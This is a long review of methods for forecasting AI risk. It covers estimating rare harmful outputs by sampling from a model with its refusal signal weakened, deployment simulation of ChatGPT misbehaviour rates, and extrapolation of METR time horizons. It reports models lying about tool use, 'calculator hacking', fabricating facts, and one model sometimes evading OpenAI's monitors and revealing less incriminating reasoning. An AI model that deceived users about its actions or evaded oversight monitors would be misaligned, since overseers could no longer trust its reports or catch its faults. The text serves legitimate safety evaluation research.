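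Researchers disagree about whether a safety team should want a forecast that tends to overestimate risk. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) compared ways of estimating probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion on very small language models. Their own method had less bias and usually did best when they penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally. When they penalised underestimates much more heavily, an older method that tended to overestimate could do better, and they suggest that cautious audits of catastrophic risk may prefer such a method. Schwarzer and Niekum reply, in effect, that an overestimate whose size depends on the shape of the tail is not a reliable safety margin. They would make the forecast as accurate as possible and then add an explicit margin, which seems better because reviewers can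 see how large it is.

They also propose training the model itself so that its highest scores follow the line. A version designed to change the model as little as possible cut the squared forecast error on the toxic prompts by a factor of 3.2. But they warn that training against a risk score can make the score a worse measure of risk, for example if the model learns to put the harmful content later in its reply.

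### Sampling from a less safe model

Forecasts of this kind need good elicitation probabilities, and estimating these takes many samples when harmful replies are rare. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, showed that checking one reply per request can miss many harmful answers. They gave five models 313 harmful requests without any jailbreak. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when it gave only its most likely reply. After 10,000 sampled replies per request, 74% of the requests had produced at least one harmful answer. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five on this test, the share rose from 0.3% to 18%.

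To reduce the number of samples, they use importance sampling. They draw replies from an altered model that is more likely to be harmful, then give each harmful reply a weight to correct for the alteration:

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{p_{\text{target}}(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\, h(x_i)$$

Here $k$ is the number of replies, $p_{\text{target}}(x_i)$ and $q(x_i)$ are the probabilities of reply $x_i$ under the original and altered models, and $h(x_i)$ is 1 if a judge model labels the reply harmful and 0 otherwise. Suppose the original model replies harmfully once in 10,000 times and the altered model does so half the time. In 500 replies, the original model would probably produce no harmful ones, while the altered model would produce about 250. If each harmful reply has a weight of 0.0002, the estimate is $250 \times 0.0002 / 500$, or one in 10,000, which matches the original model's rate.

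Angell and colleagues make the altered model by weakening the internal signal associated with refusal. It must stay close to the original, or a few replies with very large weights will dominate the estimate. They therefore blend the two models' probabilities or switch back to the original partway through a reply, and search for the settings that should give the most stable estimates. Their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

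The method requires access to the model's weights, which outside evaluators often lack, and any mistakes by the judge carry over into the estimate. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) avoids the altered model by sampling only from the original and repeatedly shifting effort towards partial replies that look more likely to turn harmful. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) describes the field as "still in its infancy".

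Angell and colleagues then used their estimates to predict risk on unseen queries. They took 25 rewordings of each of 309 requests and randomly assigned 30% of these 7,725 queries to an evaluation set and the rest to a deployment set. If $F(\tau)$ is the share of evaluation queries with an elicitation probability of at most $\tau$, the chance that at least one of $n$ new queries exceeds $\tau$ is

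$$1 - F(\tau)^n$$

For example, if one evaluation query in 1,000 exceeds the threshold, the chance that at least one of 1,000 new queries will exceed it is 63%. They report that these predictions were accurate at various thresholds.

This test is easier than the one Jones and colleagues set themselves. The deployment set was only about twice the size of the evaluation set, and a random split of the rewordings would put at least one version of almost every request in the evaluation set. The method also fits no line to the tail, so it gives no chance of exceeding the highest probability already observed. The test shows that the sampling estimates carry over to similar queries, but it provides little evidence about deployments hundreds of times larger.

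### A fixed distribution has no calendar

Jones and colleagues drew the evaluation and deployment queries for each topic from the same pool. Their simulated attackers did not adapt their tactics to the model's replies, and the model never changed. Angell and colleagues also used one pool of queries and unchanged models. This is a strength for studying scale, because any error must come from the extrapolation and not from a change in what users ask for. But it also makes the forecast for 90,000 queries the same whether they arrive in a day or over a year.

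Small changes in the queries can matter a great deal. When Angell and colleagues reworded one request without trying to defeat the safeguards, the most harmful of the 25 versions raised the chance of a harmful reply from Llama-3.1-8B from about one in 8 million to 28%. Schwarzer and Niekum deliberately mismatched the test and deployment queries for a model instructed never to reveal a password. When the test included only the mildest kind of attempt to extract the password and deployment included the other kinds, the squared forecast error rose from 3.08 to 13.83, so the typical error about doubled. They also proved that two query distributions can be almost identical by common overall measures and still differ by any amount in their highest scores.

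Jones and colleagues acknowledge that attackers may adapt and that users may use models in new ways, though they hope past queries will represent future ones for many kinds of risk. They also suggest repeating the forecast during deployment. The highest elicitation probability so far would show how close the model was to failing, and refitting the line would give a prediction of how much longer the deployment could continue at low risk. They argue that repeating the forecast would make it less vulnerable to shifts in the queries, but they did not test this.

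Refitting should help with gradual drift, since each forecast has to hold only until the next one. It offers less protection against a sudden jump, such as one caused by a new jailbreak, because the new scores arrive only once people are using the jailbreak. The developer must also choose how many past queries to include. Older queries may be out of date, but a fit to only the most recent ones uses fewer scores and must extrapolate further. A change to the model or its safeguards would make the old scores obsolete, however recent the queries.

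Schwarzer and Niekum show that a developer who knows high scores will become at most $\rho$ times as common as they were in the test can allow for this by forecasting for $\rho n$ queries instead of $n$. In the invented example, if high-scoring queries of every kind became ten times as common, 100,000 queries would carry the risk that the line gives for a million. The worst-query risk would rise from 10% to 32%, and the aggregate risk from 44% to more than 99%.

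With a trend, $\rho$ depends on time. If the share of high-scoring queries doubled every four months, $\rho$ would be 8 after a year. A random split of queries collected at one time gives no information about the doubling time, so the developer would have to estimate it from dated records of real traffic.

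## Predicted and observed misbehaviour in ChatGPT traffic

Williams and colleagues used OpenAI's dated records of real traffic to forecast how often 20 kinds of misbehaviour would occur after a release. Their method, deployment simulation, measures the new model on requests that people sent to the previous one, whereas a persistence forecast reuses the previous model's rate of misbehaviour. Neither method extrapolates a trend. Comparing them shows how much a developer gains from measuring the new model while still assuming that users' requests will stay the same.

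### From old conversations to a forecast

The procedure has five steps:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model, and keep each conversation up to that message. Williams and colleagues call this the prefix.
2. Have the unreleased model write the next reply, in an environment as close as possible to the live product.
3. Run an automated audit of the replies, looking for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
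4. Add any new kinds to the list, fix the graders' instructions, and take the share of replies with each fault as the forecast of its rate.
5. After release, run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compare the results.

The forecast is that model $X$ will misbehave in its own deployment at the same rate as when it replies to conversation prefixes from model $Y$'s deployment. The simulation covers only one reply per conversation, so it misses users who change tactics after a refusal. In early experiments, simulating several turns brought no meaningful improvement.

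The main study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four models of the GPT-5 series, all in the "Thinking" versions that reason before they reply:

| Model | Dates of the conversations | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7 August to 11 November 2025 | 200,000 |
| GPT-5.1 | 12 November to 9 December 2025 | 200,000 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 to 31 January 2026 | 200,000 |
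| GPT-5.4 | 12 to 26 March 2026 | 700,000 |

The team forecast each model's behaviour using prefixes from conversations with the previous model. For GPT-5.4, it measured the outcome between 7 and 21 days after release, so the test shows how well the forecast held in the first few weeks but not in later months.

Eleven of the 20 categories are disallowed content, such as hate or help with violent crime. The other nine are mostly forms of deception, such as inventing the output of a tool or falsely claiming to have finished a task. GPT-5 Thinking graded the last reply in each conversation, and for the second group it also read the model's private reasoning. The forecast and the observed rate both rely on its grades. If it misses half of all cases in both, the two will still agree, so a good match doesn't show that either number is the true rate.

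### How far off the forecasts were

Williams and colleagues mostly report the symmetric multiplicative error, which is the larger of the two ratios between a forecast $\hat r$ and the observed rate $r$:

$$\max\left(\frac{\hat r}{r}, \frac{r}{\hat r}\right)$$

The error is the larger of the predicted and observed rates divided by the smaller, so a perfect forecast has an error of 1. If a fault occurs in 10 of every 100,000 replies, forecasts of 15 and 6.67 per 100,000 both have an error of 1.5. Half a case is added to every count to avoid dividing by zero, so no cases in 200,000 replies becomes a rate of 0.25 per 100,000.

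OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of 1.5 and warns that the worst errors can be roughly ten times larger. The median error is small enough to distinguish a fault that occurs once in 1,000 replies from one that occurs once in 10,000, but too large to reliably detect a 30% increase.

Across 60 forecasts (20 categories for each of GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4), the correlation between the logarithms of the predicted and observed rates was 0.91. Some faults are a hundred times as common as others, so any forecast that puts the common ones above the rare ones will correlate well. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for persistence.

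The direction of the errors matters more for safety, because a developer who relies on an underestimate will be too optimistic about the risk. In the GPT-5.4 forecasts, the nine largest errors were all underestimates. The simulation predicted extremist content in 1.3 of every 100,000 replies, but the observed rate was 4.6. For replies that encourage emotional dependence, it predicted 10.6 per 100,000, and the observed rate was 32.1. The largest overestimate was off by a factor of only 1.5. One release is too little evidence to establish a lasting bias.

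### Predicting the direction of change

OpenAI usually tests a new model on real prompts that made earlier models misbehave, called Challenging Prompts in its system cards (the safety reports it publishes with new models). The failure rate on these hard cases does not directly estimate the rate in ordinary use, but it can suggest whether a new model will be better or worse than the last one. Williams and colleagues compared both methods on that question across nine categories and three changes of model.

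Where the observed rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases (92%) and Challenging Prompts in 7 (54%). Three of the six Challenging Prompts failures were for extremism, where every model scored zero and the test therefore predicted no change. Excluding those three cases makes the gap much smaller, with 9 of 10 correct for the simulation and 7 of 10 for Challenging Prompts. Over all 27 cases, including those where the rate hardly changed, the simulation was correct in 20 and Challenging Prompts in 16.

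For these predictions, the team compared two simulations on the same prefixes, one with the old model and one with the new. Any fault in the simulation that affects both models equally cancels out in the comparison, but it can still bias the forecast of the rate itself.

### The test against persistence

Williams and colleagues had registered in advance the hypothesis that simulation would forecast GPT-5.4's rates better than persistence. The data did not support it. Simulation scored better in 11 of 20 categories, barely more than half. These eight categories include its clearest successes and failures, with rates per 100,000 replies:

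| Category | Simulation | Persistence | Observed | Error, simulation | Error, persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 198.2 | 65.0 | 206.8 | 1.0 | 3.2 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 22.6 | 45.0 | 17.6 | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 15.9 | 25.0 | 15.9 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| Hate | 25.1 | 17.9 | 39.0 | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| Harassment | 36.5 | 56.0 | 63.4 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
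| Emotional reliance | 10.6 | 12.6 | 32.1 | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| Fabricated facts | 127.2 | 267.7 | 322.3 | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| Calculator hacking | 1.7 | 11.0 | 35.2 | 20.7 | 3.2 |

The registered test used a log score. If $p$ is the forecast rate and $\hat\theta$ the observed share of replies with the fault, the score for a category is

$$-\left[\hat\theta \log p + (1 - \hat\theta)\log(1 - p)\right]$$

Williams and colleagues averaged the difference between the two methods over the 20 categories. They then recalculated this average with the signs of the differences reversed in every possible combination, to find how often chance alone would favour the simulation at least as much as the real data did. This happened in about two thirds of the combinations (p = 0.6567).

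Common faults dominate this score because an error in a common category affects more replies. In ten-thousandths, the simulation scored 10.0 worse than persistence on fabricated facts, 5.7 worse on calculator hacking and 9.7 better on lying about tools. Across the other 17 categories combined, it scored 0.5 worse. The overall result therefore depends heavily on three categories, and is weak evidence that either method is better or that the two are equally good.

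Simulation came closer than persistence in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 that changed less. Some split like this is almost inevitable, because the error of a persistence forecast is exactly the factor by which the rate changed. When that factor is below 1.5, a simulation with a typical error of about 1.5 will usually be less accurate than persistence. When a rate triples, persistence is off by a factor of 3, so a simulation can be off by nearly that much and still be closer.

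Williams and colleagues reasonably argue that large changes matter most to a safety team. But nobody knows before release which rates will change, so a developer can't choose the simulation for those 11 categories and persistence for the rest. The developer can, however, see where the two forecasts disagree. For GPT-5.4, they differed by a factor of at least 1.5 in eight categories, and the simulation was closer to the observed rate in four of them, so a large predicted change was not a reason to prefer the simulation's forecast.

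### Correcting the rate, or extending its trend

For harassment, comparing simulations of the old and new models gives a better estimate than simulating the new model alone. The simulation gave 36.5 per 100,000 for GPT-5.4, far below both GPT-5.2's real rate of 56.0 and the 63.4 observed for GPT-5.4. But simulating GPT-5.2 on its own conversations had given 37.6, about a third below its real rate. The two simulated rates therefore suggested that GPT-5.4 would produce harassment about as often as GPT-5.2.

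A developer could therefore multiply the old observed rate by the simulated change:

$$\hat r(X) = r(Y) \times \frac{r(X \to Y)}{r(Y \to Y)}$$

For harassment this gives 54.4, an error of 1.2 instead of 1.7. Over the nine disallowed-content categories with published figures for both simulations, the typical error (the geometric mean) falls from 1.48 to 1.39, compared with 1.65 for persistence. The correction uses each method for what it does well, taking the level from persistence and the change from the simulation. However, it makes four of the nine forecasts worse and was not preregistered, so it needs testing on another release.

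The same figures allow a rough test of a projection that includes trend. For each of the nine categories, the projection assumes that the rate changes by the same proportion at the next release as it did at the last. Hate, for example, fell from 38.0 per 100,000 with GPT-5.1 to 17.8 with GPT-5.2, so the projected rate for GPT-5.4 is 8.3, but the observed rate was 39.0. Across GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the two releases with enough history, this projection does worse than persistence in 14 of 18 cases. Its typical error for GPT-5.4 is 2.2.

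The bias-variance argument suggests that a trend projected from only two points will predict badly. Still, the rates show little sign of rising steadily with the models' capabilities. The rate for hate went from 11.4 to 38.0, 17.8 and then 39.0 over the four models, presumably because their training and instructions differed.

### How far the late update matters

The team registered its first GPT-5.4 forecasts on 6 March 2026, before release. After release, the team made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, a day before any member looked at the outcomes. The final analysis corrected two mistakes that the team found after seeing the results. One was a copying error that gave GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7 and made persistence look worse than it was.

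Williams and colleagues report the comparison at each stage:

| Forecasts | Better than persistence | p | Better than Challenging Prompts | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before release | 11 of 20 | 0.64 | 7 of 9 | 0.13 |
| Updated, outcomes unseen | 12 of 20 | 0.20 | 8 of 9 | 0.006 |
| After corrections | 11 of 20 | 0.66 | 6 of 9 | 0.047 |

The forecasts fixed before release also failed to beat persistence, so that failure doesn't depend on the update. The advantage over Challenging Prompts is less certain. It was not statistically significant in the pre-release forecasts, and although the final p-value is below 0.05, Williams and colleagues say it should not count as confirmation. The Challenging Prompts baseline was also fragile, because the team converted test scores into rates by fitting a line through only three earlier models for each category. For non-violent wrongdoing, the line predicted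 0.7 per 100,000, but the observed rate was 11.4.

### Calculator hacking and the sources of error

In calculator hacking, a model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as though it had run a search. The behaviour appeared with GPT-5.1, perhaps because training rewarded searching. The simulation predicted that its rate would fall from 11.0 per 100,000 replies to 1.7 in GPT-5.4, but it rose to 35.2. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that errors of this size limit how much people can rely on the method in its current form.

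To find the cause of such errors, they also simulated GPT-5.4 on prefixes from its own deployment. This splits the error of a forecast in two:

$$\log\frac{r(5.4 \to 5.2)}{r(5.4)} = \log\frac{r(5.4 \to 5.2)}{r(5.4 \to 5.4)} + \log\frac{r(5.4 \to 5.4)}{r(5.4)}$$

The first term on the right is the prefix error, which comes from using conversations with the older model. The second is the environment error, which comes from differences between the simulation and the live product. The two errors can cancel each other. Suppose a fault actually occurs 20 times per 100,000 replies, but in simulation it occurs 10 times with GPT-5.4's own prefixes and 15 times with GPT-5.2's. The simulated environment halves the rate and the older prefixes raise it by half, so the forecast of 15 is too low by a factor of only 1.33.

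The environment caused most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. With a perfect environment, the worst remaining error would have been about 2.5. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was software that generated replies differently from the live product, and they have since changed that software. They find this encouraging because repairing a simulation is easier than predicting what users will ask next.

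The prefix error is the more informative part for judging how quickly risk estimates go out of date, because it isolates the effect of changes in what users ask. It is small, at most a factor of 2.5, but the midpoint of the GPT-5.2 sample is only about ten weeks before that of the GPT-5.4 sample. The result shows that requests to ChatGPT changed slowly enough over that period for old conversations to remain useful, but it doesn't show whether they would still be useful after a year.

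### Which weeks to sample

Williams and colleagues drew their prefixes from each entire deployment. A long window covers more kinds of use and averages out seasonal changes, while a short, recent one is closer to the traffic the new model will receive. They later thought the short window might have been better.

The median category's rate varied more within one deployment than between neighbouring releases. This comparison uses weekly rates for the first three models and excludes GPT-5.4, which had only two weeks of data. Above the 75th percentile, rates varied more between releases, so the largest changes came with new models. Even when the developer ships no new model, a rate measured in the first week after release may be a poor guide to the rate in the tenth week. Changes to the model's standing instructions account for some unknown part of this variation.

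Chance probably accounts for another part. If the weekly rates come from the samples of about 200,000 conversations, GPT-5 contributed about 14,500 a week. A fault that occurs 10 times per 100,000 replies would appear once or twice in an average week, and quite often not at all. Its measured rate would swing widely even if the true rate stayed the same. Common faults such as fabricated facts would appear dozens of times a week, so swings of that size would be evidence that their true rate had changed.

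A recent window can still provide a large sample, since ChatGPT produces far more conversations in a week than the team used in total. The main drawback is the loss of seasonal coverage. A model released in September might receive many homework requests of a kind that are rare in July, in which case conversations from the previous September would give a better estimate. A developer could check this by simulating the current model on conversations from both periods and comparing the misbehaviour rates.

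### Forecasting from old public conversations

Outside evaluators cannot access OpenAI's logs, so Williams and colleagues repeated the simulations with 100,000 conversations from the public WildChat dataset, held with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 between 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from 1.75 with recent OpenAI traffic to 2.44 with WildChat. The WildChat simulations also identified which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing.

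That is a surprisingly small average loss for requests two or three years out of date, but errors differed sharply between categories. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, ran a slightly larger version of the test with five models. In the six categories most closely tied to tools and multi-step work, errors were about 37 times larger than in the other categories. WildChat contains little such work. About two-thirds of the conversations they sampled had no more than two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting.

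Old requests still predicted misbehaviour in ordinary conversation fairly well, but did so very poorly where people had started using models in new ways. WildChat's age is only part of the difference, since its users had agreed to publish their conversations and may never have resembled typical ChatGPT customers.

Outsiders also usually can't see a model's private reasoning. In Williams and colleagues' test, the average error for the deceptive categories rose from 2.5 to 3.1 when graders couldn't see it. The difference was not statistically significant, though Sheahan and Carroll found that errors for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled.

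### Behaviour outside the simulation's reach

For their main results, Williams and colleagues used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They excluded temporary chats, business accounts, conversations with file attachments, and use through the API or the coding tool Codex. Someone planning a crime might well choose a temporary chat or decline to share data, so the forecasts may miss some of the traffic that matters most for misuse.

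Rare faults also go undetected. OpenAI says its experiments could not be expected to measure behaviours that occur less than about once in 200,000 messages. Even at that rate, an estimate would be imprecise, because 200,000 replies would contain one case on average and none more than a third of the time. An unknown kind of misbehaviour has to be more frequent to be found. Williams and colleagues assumed that their audit would notice anything that appeared at least ten times among about 700,000 real conversations. To be nearly sure of ten appearances, a fault must occur about 20 times on average, or once in 35,000 conversations. The audit found nothing new in GPT-5.4's real traffic, but that is little evidence against a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million. Failures that rare call for targeted tests or tail forecasting.

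The audit had one success. Applied retrospectively to a simulation of GPT-5.1, it would have found calculator hacking before release, even though the old conversations contained no examples of it. Calculator hacking was fairly common, so this case doesn't show how well the audit would detect a subtle fault.

A new model can also have new abilities that change what people ask for. People don't ask a chatbot to reorganise a company's files until it can open them, so logs from earlier models contain no such requests. Williams and colleagues warn against taking their results as evidence that the method would still work after a sudden change of this kind.

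Tasks that use tools are also hard to test, because an unreleased model can't safely act on live systems and the files and websites it would have used may have changed. For coding agents, the team had another language model simulate the tools' responses, and gave it the original transcript, a copy of the code from the time, past tool responses and access to read-only network services. They tested this on about 120,000 tasks from OpenAI's own employees. When a judge model was asked to pick the real transcript from a pair, it chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing, compared with 11.6% when the simulator lacked these resources. The simulated fault rates for GPT-5.4 were also close to the real ones. A model that takes a very different path from the original would still get responses that the simulator had to invent.

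### Forecasts in later system cards

OpenAI has since published simulation forecasts for new models. Its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) estimated that about 56 of every 100,000 replies would break the company's harassment policy before its other safeguards acted. The card called the method experimental and acknowledged that some estimates had significant biases.

That forecast was never fairly tested. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) reports that the simulation had changed too much since April for GPT-5.5's production rates to be compared with the April estimates. OpenAI promised to prioritise such checks in future. This time, it reported how well the revised simulation reproduced GPT-5.5's known rates from GPT-5.5's own conversations, with a median error of 1.2. This measures only the environment error, so it shows that the simulation had become more faithful but does not account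 for changes in what users ask.

The July card also forecast 8.6 harassment violations per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in that release. This is less than a sixth of April's estimate for GPT-5.5, but OpenAI found no significant difference in harassment between the two models when it simulated both with the revised method. Most of the drop therefore seems to come from a change in measurement, so a time series of the two published forecasts would greatly overstate the improvement.

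The card reported statistically significant changes in only two categories. Disallowed sexual content rose by 40%, and bad responses on mental health fell by roughly 40%. OpenAI used a significance threshold of 0.1 without correcting for the number of categories, so up to one in ten unchanged categories could appear to have changed by chance.

By September the comparison had moved to coding agents. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation of more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks in which Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. It also reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning, and that Astra could sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors when testers instructed it to. Astra also did better on other tests in the card, so much of the improvement may be real. But if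 the monitor that raised the flags relied on the model's reasoning, some of the drop in flags could come from weaker detection.

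## Methods for extrapolating capability growth

The misbehaviour rates in ChatGPT traffic went up and down between releases, so extending the last change did worse than assuming no change. But measured capabilities have mostly gone up, so an evaluator who assumes they will stay level will probably be wrong within months. How fast they will rise is harder to predict. Forecasters extrapolate from the length of task that models can complete, an index that combines many benchmarks (fixed sets of test problems), or scores on a single benchmark.

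### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) uses 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest takes a person a second and the longest about 30 hours. METR paid skilled professionals to attempt most of them, and used the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts as each task's length. Each model then attempted each task about eight times.

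For each model, Kwa and colleagues fitted a logistic curve to its successes and failures:

$$p = \sigma\big(\beta(\log h - \log t)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here $p$ is the chance of success on a task of length $t$, and $\beta$ sets how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. When $t$ equals $h$, the bracket is zero and $p$ is 50%, so $h$ is the model's 50% time horizon.

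METR estimated that GPT-5 has a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*). These two points determine the curve and give a $\beta$ of about 0.8. On this curve, GPT-5 has a 20% chance of completing a 12.5-hour task, and it reaches a 99% chance only on tasks of about 30 seconds.

The curve describes an average over tasks. METR's web page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, among tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

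The next step is a linear regression of the logarithm of the horizon on the model's release date:

$$\log h = a + b \times \text{date}$$

The doubling time is $\ln 2 / b$. Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of 207 days for frontier models from 2019 to early 2025, with a 95% interval from 166 to 240. They got the interval by resampling the task families, tasks and runs 10,000 times and refitting the line each time.

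They are more confident in this slope than in any single model's horizon. Tasks that take people the same amount of time can differ greatly in difficulty for models, so a suite that happens to contain tasks that are easy for models raises every model's horizon. But an error that doubles every horizon leaves the doubling time unchanged.

Gary Marcus's *Misplaced panic over AI progress* argues that succeeding half the time is a low bar, and that nobody knows how the curves look at 95% or 99%. This matters for a forecast of the growth rate only if horizons at different success rates grow at different speeds. Kwa and colleagues found almost the same doubling time at 80% success (204 days) as at 50%, although the 80% horizons were four to six times shorter. They had too few tasks to measure 95%, so Marcus is right that the curves at the higher success rates are unknown.

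### Which years to include

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), which introduced a larger set of tasks, reported three doubling times that differ only in how far back the regression goes. The longest horizon at the time was about five hours, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Projected forward for a year, it gives very different results:

| Models included | Doubling time | Growth in one year | A five-hour horizon after one year |
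|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | about 196 days | 3.6 times | 18 hours |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times | 34 hours |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times | 86 hours |

The choice of window also trades bias against variance. If growth sped up in 2024, a line fitted to all the data since 2019 will be too shallow. But a window that starts in 2024 contains fewer models, so two or three strong releases near its end can steepen the line. An analyst who picks the starting year after looking at the chart also tends to overestimate how sharply growth changed.

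Kwa and colleagues had already found signs of a change. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, was further above the long-run trend than chance would easily explain (p = 0.006). To check the method, they estimated the trend from 2023–2025 models without the suite's very short tasks and found that it agreed with the trend since 2019, although growth was about 20% faster. This is a kind of backtest, but it runs from recent models to old ones, so it provides little evidence of how well the trend predicts future models.

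In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) discusses her forecast, made on 14 January 2026, of the longest 50% horizon at the end of the year. The long-run trend implied slightly less than 20 hours, but she raised her median to 24 because growth might have sped up. Her 20th and 80th percentiles were 15 and 40 hours. Within weeks, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released two and a half months after Opus 4.5. Cotra, who by then worked at METR, did not take the exact figure literally but concluded that her forecast was much too low.

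The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, first estimated that the length of cyber task that models can complete was doubling every 8 months, and later revised this to 4.7 months. Over a year, the original rate multiplies task length by 2.8 and the revised rate by 5.9. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) reports that newer models then exceeded the revised trend too.

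If a trend is right, new models should fall on both sides of the line. AISI's forecasts missed twice in the same direction, which suggests that the fitted growth rate was too low, not just that the data were noisy. A single break in the trend could have caused both misses, because a regression that includes models from before the break lags behind the new trend until those models make up a small part of the data.

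### Exponential and S-shaped curves

Exponential growth in anything physical eventually stops. Marcus compares the forecasts to assuming that a baby who doubled in weight in four months will keep doubling until it leaves for university. He lists possible limits, including energy, chips and problems whose solutions nobody can check formally. A forecaster might therefore prefer an S-shaped (logistic) curve, which starts out exponential and levels off at a ceiling $L$:

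$$y(t) = \frac{L}{1+e^{-k(t-t_0)}}$$

Long before the midpoint $t_0$, this is almost exactly the exponential $Le^{k(t-t_0)}$. Dividing one by the other gives

$$\frac{y(t)}{Le^{k(t-t_0)}} = 1 - \frac{y(t)}{L}$$

When the S-curve has reached 1% of its ceiling, it is 1% below the exponential, and at 10% of its ceiling it is 10% below. Measurements of recent time horizons are uncertain by a factor of two or more, which would hide the difference until the S-curve was about halfway to its ceiling.

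Suppose the horizon is 12 hours, has been doubling about every four months, and follows an S-curve with a ceiling of 100 hours. The S-curve is now 12% below the exponential that matches its early growth, a gap nobody could detect. A forecaster who extended an exponential from 12 hours would predict 96 hours in one year and 768 in two, while the S-curve gives 52 and 90.

METR uses an exponential curve because it fit the data on AI models from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which rises to infinity at a fixed date. It rejects the logistic curve because growth has shown no sign of slowing, and without a slowdown, small differences in the data produce very different estimates of the ceiling. That is a good reason not to estimate a ceiling from these data, but a ceiling may still exist, and the exponential fit cannot predict when it will start to slow growth.

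The data are just as poor at ruling out curves that bend upwards. The original *AI 2027* scenario, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, included a curve in which each doubling takes less time than the last. This curve put the 80% horizon at four hours by the end of 2025. In the discussion that tdo started, one commenter called GPT-5's horizon of 25 minutes strong evidence against it. But *The Real World vs the Graphs*, by the technology writer Ramez Naam, reports that Claude Mythos Preview reached about four hours in early 2026, only a few months later than the curve projected. A fast exponential could pass through the same point, so this result does not confirm the upward-bending curve.

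### Changes to the measuring instrument

GPT-5's horizon was 137 minutes on the original suite and 214 minutes on the new suite, which METR reported in January 2026. Anyone who compared the old figure for GPT-5 with a new figure for a later model would have counted this 56% increase as progress.

On 3 March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its regularisation, a penalty that keeps a fitted curve from taking extreme shapes. *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (METR, March 2026) reports that the correction cut the time horizons of recent models by up to 20%. Opus 4.6's horizon, for example, fell from about 14.5 hours to about 12. The penalty has the most influence when the data constrain the curve least, as they do for models that succeed at nearly every task.

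A 20% cut is about a third of a doubling, or roughly a month of progress at an 89-day doubling time. The correction therefore matters little to a forecast of horizons two years from now. It matters more to a claim that growth has sped up in the last few months, because it affects the newest models most.

The shortage of long tasks is a bigger problem. Estimating a model's 50% point requires both tasks it completes and tasks it fails. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that the hardest tasks took people about 30 hours and that Opus 4.6 could solve some of them. METR's 95% interval for the model was about 5 to 66 hours. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing one task might have moved the estimate from 14.5 hours to 8 or 20.

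An interval that wide makes the apparent doubling time uncertain. Lee puts GPT-5's horizon at about three hours, and Opus 4.6 came out six months later. If Opus 4.6's horizon was 12 hours, the horizon had doubled twice, or once every three months. At the lower end of the interval, the doubling time would be about seven months, and at the upper end about six weeks. The true uncertainty is somewhat smaller, since some of the error affects both models equally, but two models are too few to tell whether growth had sped up.

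In May 2026, METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. Longer tasks are expensive to make. METR pays people at least $50 an hour to attempt them, so one attempt at a 160-hour task would cost $8,000 or more, and Lee doubts that many experienced programmers would set aside several weeks for it.

METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out in November and added tasks that would take people much longer. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report in The Information that the horizon was now doubling roughly every 3.6 months, and that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models could finish tasks that would take people about a working week.

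This allows a rough check of the three windows. They predict horizons of 14, 22 and 45 hours for September 2026, when OpenAI released Astra, starting from five hours at the release of Opus 4.5 in November 2025. A working week is closest to 45 hours, the prediction from the window that starts in 2024. The change of tasks may account for part of the rise, as it did for GPT-5, so the result favours the recent window but does not establish that 89 days was the right figure.

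### Epoch's capability index

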